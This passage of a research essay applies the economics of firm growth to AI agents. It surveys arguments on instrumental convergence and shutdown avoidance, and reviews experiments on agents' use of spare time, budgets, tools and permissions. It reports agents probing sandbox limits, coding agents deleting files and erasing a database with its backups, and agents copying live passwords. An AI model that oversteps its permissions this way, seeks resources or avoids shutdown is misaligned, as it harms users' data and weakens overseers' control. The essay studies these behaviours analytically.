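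Managers may leave capacity idle because they enjoy having less to do. An AI agent presumably has no such preference unless training gave it one, so it lacks one of the things that stop firms from expanding. The provider could still sell the agent's spare computing time to another customer, but the agent will take this opportunity cost into account only if its instructions or training make it do so.

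The bakery's driver needed the owner's permission to start a midday round, but a software agent can often act if it has a working password, whether or not anyone meant to authorise the action. People also tend to grant access in large units, such as a whole folder when the task needs one file. An agent may therefore be able to do much more than its user intended.

### How much spare computing would an agent use?

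Suppose an agent has 100 units of computing power. Its task takes 30 units, with an error rate of 4 per cent, and each additional 10 units halves that rate.

| Units used | Error rate | Error removed by the last 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | – |
| 40 | 2% | 2 points |
| 50 | 1% | 1 point |
| 60 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 70 | 0.25% | 0.25 points |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.03 points |

An agent that needs only 95 per cent accuracy will stop at 30 units, because it has already reached 96 per cent. An agent that loses 0.8 points of its score for every 10 units it uses will stop at 50, because the next 10 would remove only half a point of error. An agent that minimises error and faces no penalty for computing will use all 100 units, even though the last 10 make almost no difference.

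None of these agents has a growth goal, and all start with the same 70 spare units, but they use different amounts because their aims and costs differ. A developer can therefore limit an agent's computing by setting a target or charging for use. But if the agent can't be sure it has reached a 95 per cent target and is instructed to be as sure as possible, it could use all 70 spare units for checking.

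### When would it want more?

Now suppose each agent could have another 100 units. The agents that stopped at 30 and 50 have no use for them, because they aren't using all the computing they already have. The shadow price of computing capacity is zero for both. Only the agent already using all its computing would gain, by reducing its error slightly further.

Idle computing gives an agent no reason to seek more computing. An agent that seeks more while it has plenty to spare must be doing so for some other reason, such as a larger task it expects later or a habit from training.

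But idle computing can make other things more valuable. Suppose the agent that stopped at 50 could do a second task worth 5 points, which takes 40 units and requires access to a customer database. It would lose 3.2 points for the computing, so permission to read the database is worth 1.8 points. If the agent had only 50 units, it couldn't do both tasks, and the permission would be worth nothing unless it gave up the first task. The idle computing makes the permission valuable, just as the bakery's idle mixers and ovens gave the manager a reason to buy a second wrapping machine.

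An agent could also need data, a tool or another task to use its idle capability. Monitoring for expansion should therefore cover the access and work an agent requests as well as how much computing it uses.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is a similar idea. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a system does best when one more unit of resources would help equally in each of its parts. If it would help more in one part than another, the system should move resources to that part. But an agent can't turn spare computing into permission to read a database. It has to get permission from somebody else, so an imbalance within the agent can become a reason to acquire something from outside.

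Knowledge can also be the missing item. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic model of an AI that makes paperclips. Today's methods require certain metals and machines, so other resources go unused. In the model, the AI can spend some of its resources on learning to make paperclips from other materials, and may continue until it can use everything. This resembles Penrose's idea that people discover new services in what they already have. But the AI has a reason to keep discovering new uses only because it never has enough paperclips.

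### Are more resources useful for almost any aim?

Many writers on AI safety think that an AI system with any open-ended aim would seek resources. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced systems would have such tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". One of his examples is a robot whose only aim is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing would improve its search for moves, and money would buy chess books and lessons. The robot would therefore have a reason to acquire both, even though it doesn't care about being large. Omohundro treated using resources efficiently as a separate drive from acquiring more of them.

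In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument. He proposed that some intermediate goals would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, which is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have good reason to do something without one, as most people do when they fill in their tax returns.

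Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, came closest to putting Penrose's kind of argument into mathematics, though for a different purpose. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent decides how to allocate its resources among them. Suppose the agent's aim doesn't depend on what happens in one of the regions, and it has resources it isn't using elsewhere. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in that region that returns all the resources it uses and produces more. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that the agent can use its unallocated resources to take a cheap lunch and still achieve its aim just as well.

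However, this proves only that the agent loses nothing by taking the extra resources. It has a positive reason to take them only if they would help it achieve its aim. The agent that needs 95 per cent accuracy could use its spare 70 units to design solar panels, but it would gain nothing, so even a small drawback would be enough to make it stop.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and asked how often the best course of action would preserve it. As a simplified example, suppose an agent must end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. If we assign the rewards to the states in every possible way, being switched off has the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements, and the agent does best by avoiding it in the other three-quarters.

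Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, keeping options open is best for at least half of the ways of shuffling any set of rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised that minimum to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in their small example.

An agent can keep its options open without using its spare capacity. Once it has avoided being switched off, it may do best to go to one state and stay there forever, leaving its other options unused. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources. Their proofs apply to agents that always choose the best course of action, and they acknowledged that real systems rarely do.

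### Why something useful may not be worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

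Gallow then asked what an ideally rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as drawn at random from all possible ones. In a single decision between any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow did find that it tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later. None of these is a general bias towards acquiring resources.

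To see how the third bias works, suppose an agent is shown five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If its preferences are random, the first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it will pass it up 80 per cent of the time. But having more choices later doesn't always mean having more power. The bias towards later choices favours Russian roulette in Gallow's example, where an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play roulette and face the same choice again if it survives.

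This is a good answer to the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to seek resources. It is less reassuring about a particular agent whose goal we know. The agent that minimises error with no penalty for using resources would accept more computing, however rare its goal is among all possible goals. Developers also don't choose goals at random, so we need to know which goals their methods tend to produce and how the agent weighs them against everything else.

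Thorstad (2026) emphasises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent can weigh a resource's usefulness against other things it values. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent could similarly use the computing it has been given but refuse to take a password that would let it do more.

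Thorstad also criticises the method of counting arrangements of rewards. Suppose we replace being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can't leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are only three others, the highest reward will be in Dreamland in 97 per cent of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, we should expect most agents to enter Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see that these states are all much the same, then we can't infer much from the number of states about whether it would avoid being switched off, either.

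I think this objection shows that the proofs can't tell us how likely a real system is to seek resources.

They show that an agent with an open-ended goal can have a reason to keep its options open, even if nobody intended it to.

### A habit without a plan

An agent might also use spare resources without reasoning about what they are good for. Developers train many agents by having them attempt many tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose half of the practice tasks need 100 units of computing and half need 30. If the score doesn't depend on how much computing the agent uses, an agent that always uses 100 units will do as well as one that judges how much each task needs, and it has less to learn. It may later use 100 units on a task that needs 30.

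Habit can also lead to acquisition. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Collecting keys makes sense when they are scarce, but when the researchers put the agent somewhere with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then cut down whole forests elsewhere.

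Thorstad doubts that such simple agents tell us much about language models, which can easily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When Thorstad suggested the strategy to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the model rejected it. But a model that answers a direct question correctly might still behave differently in the middle of a long task, so GPT-4o's answer is fairly weak evidence that it doesn't tend to hoard.

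In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler gives a broader reason to doubt that AI systems will have drives like those of animals. Animals inherit their drives from ancestors that survived and reproduced. Developers select AI models for how well they do tasks, and normally don't reward a model for staying in operation or acquiring resources for its own use. Drexler compares this to breeding cattle for docility. A system trained to win games needn't tend to play often. On this view, Omohundro's chess robot might play brilliantly when somebody started a game and otherwise do nothing.

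Drexler's argument is strongest between tasks and weaker during a task, because training for task performance could itself teach an agent to use every resource it can reach. Drexler accepts that the instrumental convergence argument holds for systems that pursue final goals. Models also learn from text by and about people who seek power and resources, and may imitate them in some situations. Drexler thinks developers can change such learned patterns more easily than they could change a basic drive.

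A reply comes from *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, which argues that an AI must persistently pursue some targets to do well on long tasks, and that these needn't be the targets its developers trained it on. If so, a model trained only for tasks might still have aims that continue after the task is done. The essay compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who had many children, yet people later invented birth control. The comparison shows that training can produce unintended aims, but not that those aims will be open-ended.

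### When people find it more work

An AI system can also expand because the people who run it keep finding new uses for it. This explanation requires the least of the system, which needs no aim beyond its current task and doesn't have to notice opportunities. Penrose's theory also applies almost literally here, because it is about firms and the system is one of the firm's resources.

Suppose a company buys an AI agent to sort invoices. An accountant notices that it can also spot late payments, so the company gives it access to customer records. The sales department then asks it to write reminders, for which it needs an email account. After a year, the agent has more permissions, more data and a larger computing budget, but it never asked for any of them. An outsider who saw only the growing list of permissions might wrongly conclude that the agent was seeking power, but could correct the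 mistake by checking who requested each one.

Hadfield and Koh think AI could lead firms into more industries, partly because agents may become good at transferring what they learn in one field to another. An agent that had learned to schedule bread deliveries might also be able to schedule a taxi fleet. If agents' skills transfer this well, a firm will have many more unused services to find, but it will be harder to predict from its existing skills which industry it will enter next.

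A firm has less reason to find new uses for an agent's idle capacity if it rents the agent by the hour than if it has paid for a year in advance. The same is true of other resources.

Competition might even give an AI system a growth goal that its programmers never chose. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) presents a thought experiment in which companies hand their decisions over to AI in a market where firms that grow and retain their earnings tend to survive. The AI systems that remained would be the ones that pursued growth. Like Alchian's argument about selection, this one works only if competition among firms is intense.

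## What do AI agents do with spare time, budget, tools and permissions?

In experiments, AI agents often use spare capacity, sometimes pointlessly, but researchers have reported few attempts to get more. Coding agents come closest to trying when they pick up passwords their task didn't call for. Most of the experiments gave agents little chance to acquire anything, so they are better evidence of how agents use spare capacity than of whether they seek more.

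### Spare time

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each without giving them a task. After each reply, the software restarted the agent with a note the agent had written to itself, for ten rounds in all. The agent could only save notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator.

In seven of the 18 runs the agent took up a project, in four it experimented on its own behaviour, and in seven it reflected on its own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reflected on its own nature in every run. In one run, o3 worked on a method that finds short routes by imitating the scent trails of ants, and added a second scent to mark routes to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea but had no way to run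 it, so it went through the code step by step and found four bugs.

A tool for running code would have made o3's spare time more useful, much as access to a database did for the agent in the earlier example. o3 could have asked the operator for one but didn't. None of the other agents asked for more capabilities either, or tried to keep going after the session ended.

These agents used their time without trying to acquire anything, but 18 runs can't rule out an occasional tendency to do so. If agents requested more capabilities in one run in ten, there would still be a 15 per cent chance of seeing no requests in 18 runs. The prompt described the agents as "designed for continuous exploration" and said they had to choose what to explore, so an agent that started a project may have been following its instructions.

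In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four sets of files for agents to work on. The files resembled those a public office might keep for a city's budget round, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each set contained unfinished work, such as proposals awaiting review or gaps in the records. Ten models worked on the files in 1,800 runs of up to 50 steps each, under three open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want."

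The agents read the records in 97 per cent of the runs. But in 80.3 per cent they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of steps or time, which Kozachek and Srivastava call idle. Agents produced something in 18.7 per cent of the runs by a looser measure that also counts setting themselves a task. Even this measure overstates the output of some models. Apertus-8B, a small Swiss model, produced something in 90 per cent of its runs, but wrote only boilerplate in more than half of its runs.

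On average, the idle agents spent about 18 of their 50 steps rereading files. One read the introductory file at its first step and again at its fiftieth. This looks much more like habit than a plan for using the time.

Nine of the ten models mentioned at least one piece of the unfinished business in 72 per cent of their runs, but worked on one in only 4.3 per cent. In Penrose's theory, a manager who has free hours and has spotted a good use for them will usually act. These agents had the time and had identified a use for it, but they may have lacked a goal that the work would serve, or any sign that they had the authority to do it. In about a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask a person for one, so the study counted it as idle even if it would have asked.

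When asked to write a short summary of the files, the same models produced something 86 per cent of the time. They could clearly write a file, so the open-ended runs do show capability going unused. Having useful work available made little difference by itself. In an earlier set of runs with almost nothing in the files, the agents produced something 16.0 per cent of the time, and the difference between that and 18.7 per cent can't be distinguished from chance.

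Much of this idleness may come from the choice of models. Most were small or old, and several had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. When Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable during the study, Kozachek and Srivastava replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more than a year old by November 2026. Given the instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", Sonnet 4.5 worked on unfinished business in 87 per cent of 60 runs, while the other nine models did so in 3 per cent of theirs. In another 15 runs, when told only "Do what you want", Sonnet 4.5 left a file with checkable content about 13 times. It ran through different software from the others, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap's size suggests that newer models leave much less of their time idle.

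The extra activity wasn't always useful. In 35 per cent of the 60 runs, Sonnet 4.5 left a file that contradicted the records. Developers train these models to be helpful, and Sonnet 4.5 seems to have treated a vague invitation as a request to find and do useful work. This is a kind of aim, but it comes from the user's words, and nothing in these runs suggests that the model wanted the work for its own sake.

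The university where the study took place used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. It picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of the model's files contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate. If other buyers choose the same way, selection will favour agents that leave their spare time unused. Selection had the opposite effect in the earlier example of 100 bakeries, where the businesses that used their spare time to expand ended up with most of the shops.

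One result does suggest that agents with little to do are more likely to test the limits of what they can do. They did so 0.87 times per run in the nearly empty environment, compared with 0.34 times when they had records to read. Most of these tests were mundane, such as reasoning about a blocked software library, and few were attempts to escape. The rate also depended on the prompt's exact wording. One model's rate fell from about three per run to almost none when the researchers rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning. An agent that consistently aimed to escape would probably not be so sensitive to wording.

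People can also build an agent to use its idle time. At least one open-source agent has a timer that can start it every six minutes while its user is away, with an instruction to look for something to learn. The agent reviews a list of its skills, giving priority to areas where it has few and to skills it uses often. It then tries something out and saves the scripts that work. Each round can therefore start with more skills than the last, much as Penrose's managers learn from each expansion. However, the agent's developers supplied both the aim and the timer.

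### Spare budget

An agent has little reason to use a budget it hasn't been told about. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult research questions and limited its web searches without telling it the limit.

| Limit on searches | Average number used | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
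| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |

With a limit of 100 searches per question, Gemini left about 86 unused on average, even though it got seven out of eight questions wrong. It stopped when it had an answer that seemed good enough or when it got stuck. Nobody had told it that it had searches to spare.

Liu and colleagues then showed the agent how many searches it had used and how many remained, and told it to make the best use of them. With a limit of 100, this raised the share of correct answers from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. The agent also kept improving at larger limits, whereas without the display it had stopped. It improved even with a limit of ten, which left little to spare. It got 12.8 per cent right using only 8.5 searches, so it was searching better as well as more. The advice on how to use the searches, which came with the display, may have helped as much as the numbers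 did.

Knowing the budget can also lead an agent to waste it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions using a search tool that the researchers could set to return irrelevant text. The agent could take up to eight actions per question. In one version, the prompt included this limit, a running count of actions, and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

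When the tool failed, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave most of their answers on the last of their eight allowed actions. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the same models mostly answered on the sixteenth and made roughly twice as many calls to the useless tool, but got no more questions right. A larger open model, Qwen3-32B, made 46 per cent more calls, also with no gain.

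When the researchers asked about the tool's results, the models rated them useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, so they had not misjudged the tool. In runs without a stated budget, after five useless results in a row, the small models could have got 15 to 17 per cent of the questions right by answering from memory, but they got at most 7 per cent right if they continued. An agent aiming only for correct answers should have stopped at that point, even if further searches were free.

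An aim is therefore a poor explanation for this behaviour. The agents seem to search out of habit until something stops them. A stated budget gives them a stopping point, so they work longer when the budget is larger.

Charging an agent for each call can make it stop sooner, at least if it weighs the cost. Zhang and colleagues told the agents that each call cost 0.05 and that a correct answer was worth 1, but the small models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, instead answered almost every question regardless of what it had found. Using software to force an agent to answer after it had judged five results in a row useless worked better. The agent's stopping point then generally stayed the same when the budget doubled.

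Claude Sonnet 5, the newest Anthropic model in the study, was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. It still used its whole budget on 45 per cent of the questions where the five-result rule stopped it in a separate run. The main experiments didn't test the Claude models with a doubled budget, so we don't know whether Sonnet 5 would have wasted the extra calls too.

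The size of an agent's budget may affect how much of it goes unused as much as the model does. Gemini left most of its budget unused when it had 100 searches but used most of it when it had ten, while these agents used all eight of their actions, often without knowing the limit. An agent that usually gives up after about 14 searches will exhaust a budget of eight and leave most of a budget of 100. In both studies the agents worked within the budget they were given, and neither study tested whether they would ask for more.

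### Spare tools

Many models use a tool because it is available, whether or not it helps. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) let 16 models run code while solving school maths problems. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model could solve it at least half the time without the tool. The models still averaged 0.93 calls per easy problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.10 and Google's Gemini 3 averaged 0.86.

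Gemini 3 made 0.88 calls per hard problem, almost exactly as many as on the easy ones, whereas a model that used the tool only when necessary would call it much more often on hard problems. GPT-5.2 made twice as many calls on hard problems as on easy ones, but still only 0.20 per problem. Gemini 3's accuracy on the easy problems also fell from 98 to 86 per cent when it had the tool. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the researchers selected the easy problems by how well each model had done without the tool.

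Training seems to be one source of this behaviour. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with rewards only for correct final answers. During training, its average rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per competition maths problem. Calls carried no penalty, so training favoured any call that helped even slightly, as with the agent in the earlier example that used all 100 units of computing.

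The researchers deducted 0.05 per call from the reward of 1 for a correct answer and trained the model further. On three sets of maths problems, it then averaged 1.7 calls per problem, compared with 5.1 for a model trained without the penalty. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 1.1 calls with the penalty and 2.8 without it. With the penalty, accuracy was about 1 point lower for the smaller model and about 1 point higher for the larger one. A penalty during training can therefore reduce the number of calls a model makes, although stating a price in the prompt had little effect on the small models in the search experiment. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

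Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found much the same overuse in six open models on a wider range of tasks. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, or about two per task. The tasks included simple arithmetic and questions such as the capital of France. An instruction to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed what the models did. Describing tools as "expensive" reduced the number of calls, but most of the models also answered fewer hard tasks correctly, because they needed the tools for those.

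The models might overuse tools because they can't detect when a tool is necessary. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a task. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier distinguished them correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. It may partly detect how difficult a task looks, but it also worked well among tasks of similar difficulty. The researchers then used the classifier's prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence saying either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38 per cent and reduced accuracy by only 1.7 per cent.

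So the models had the information, but it had little influence on what they did. That fits a habit of calling tools much better than an aim of collecting or using them. A firm can have the same problem if its accountant knows that a machine isn't worth running but nobody asks before switching it on.

Agents can also leave a useful tool idle. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a second search tool that always worked, but described it as slower and more expensive than the first. When the first tool failed on every search, two of the models switched after one useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched tools on only 17 per cent of the questions after four actions, and it answered 5 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent when its first tool worked. If it had a general urge to use whatever was available, it would have tried the second tool more often.

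An unnecessary tool can even make a model answer fewer questions correctly. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models got 98.2 per cent right without tools, but 63.5 per cent when they had a tool on a related subject that couldn't answer the question, such as one that looks up current distances between planets.

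Wasted tool calls explain only part of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent, although it called the tool in fewer than 8 per cent of cases. It had correctly named an anemometer before, but when given a tool for looking up the weather, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast called its tools more often and still got every question right. Llama-3.3-70B called them 76 per cent of the time and got most questions wrong, so unnecessary calls probably caused a larger share of its errors.

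Flash-Lite seems to have treated the list of tools as a description of its job and stopped answering questions that didn't call for them. A misread instruction explains this better than habit does. Paturi and colleagues found that adding one sentence to clarify what the tool was for recovered most of the lost answers and raised Flash-Lite's score to 64 per cent. In Penrose's terms, the extra resource had shrunk the model's productive opportunity.

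### Spare permissions

Coding agents often have much broader permissions than a task requires, because they work directly on a programmer's computer. An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised during a harmless task. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder might delete the only copy of some passwords along with the rubbish.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often this happens in 500 scenarios. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands, with several models in each. Every task could be completed without overstepping. The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models they tested in all four products.

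| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to overstep in Claude Code as in OpenHands. The researchers attribute the low rates in OpenHands to the fact that it asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the other products did, although that figure excludes runs that timed out. This suggests that the overeager actions weren't needed to get the work done.

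Software rules determined which actions counted as overeager. A person rechecked a sample of 50 runs and rejected about a quarter of the cases the rules had flagged, all of them from one type of scenario. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower, but not by enough to remove a difference as large as the one between Claude Code and OpenHands.

Telling an agent what it is allowed to do reduces overeager actions, but it isn't clear by how much. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, identical except for a passage setting out the allowed scope, and ran both in Claude Code. Without the passage, the rate of overeager actions rose from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 0 to 17.1 per cent for GLM-4.6.

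But the researchers picked those scenarios by hand, and they treat the difference as an upper limit, measured on tasks especially sensitive to wording. In the full set, where they also randomly varied the files, prompt style and other details, the clarity of the stated scope changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 points. MiniMax-M2.7's rate also varied when the 76 scenarios were repeated without the passage, from 6.6 per cent in one set of runs to 21.1 per cent in another. A clear statement of scope takes little effort and is probably worth including, but these results don't justify relying on it to prevent most overeager actions.

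In *SNARE*, the same team (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then built a test to find weak spots. They combined four products with five models and ran each of the 20 pairs 500 times. The agents took overeager actions in 19.5 per cent of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8 per cent for Gemini CLI with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2 per cent for OpenHands with the Chinese model GLM-5.

These figures don't show how often overeager actions happen in ordinary use, because the method devoted a growing share of its runs to the kinds of scenario that had already caused trouble and added details that put pressure on the agent. It also counted any file that the agent added or deleted without being asked. The results are more useful for comparing agents. The choice of product accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in rates, the model for 21 per cent, and particular combinations of the two for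 the rest.

OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study but was part of the worst pair in the second. The studies used different models and scenarios, so these results don't directly contradict each other. But they mean that a low rate in one test is weak evidence that a product will stay within its limits elsewhere.

Overeager actions also happen outside tests. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and one running in the code editor Cursor that erased a company's working database and its backups in 2026. Both accidents did a lot of harm, but neither agent gained resources. Agents also gained no resources from much of what they did in the tests, such as deleting files they should have kept or changing settings nobody had mentioned. An agent trying to accumulate resources would have little reason to delete a spare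 set of passwords.

Some cases do look more like acquisition. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to move a database to a new format and reuse the existing configuration. The agents opened a settings file containing live passwords, and Qu and colleagues found these copied into new files. The agents already had access to the passwords, so they were using a spare permission more than acquiring one. But a password can give access to something the task didn't require, and an agent that treats every password it finds as its own to use could expand its access quickly.

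Even here, the simplest explanation is that the agent misread the user's request to reuse the configuration as including the passwords. Agents also responded when the allowed scope was stated, which suggests that misreading is at least part of the cause, because an agent determined to overstep would have less reason to respond. Habit probably plays a part as well, since an agent that usually finishes a cleaning job by deleting everything may do so again without considering who owns the files. These tests did not measure why agents acted as they did, so a few of the apparent mistakes could have been deliberate attempts to gain access.

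An experiment could test for such an aim directly. Suppose an agent has to sort a company's invoices and sees a second useful job that requires access to a customer database. It can ask for that access without using any of its budget. Half the agents have enough budget for both jobs, and the other half have only enough for the invoices. If idle capacity encourages acquisition, the agents with spare budget should ask for access more often. If both groups ask equally often, habit or the wording of the instructions would better explain the requests. The experiment would need to include the strongest current models, which none of these studies did, because the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the older models shows that such results can go out of date quickly.
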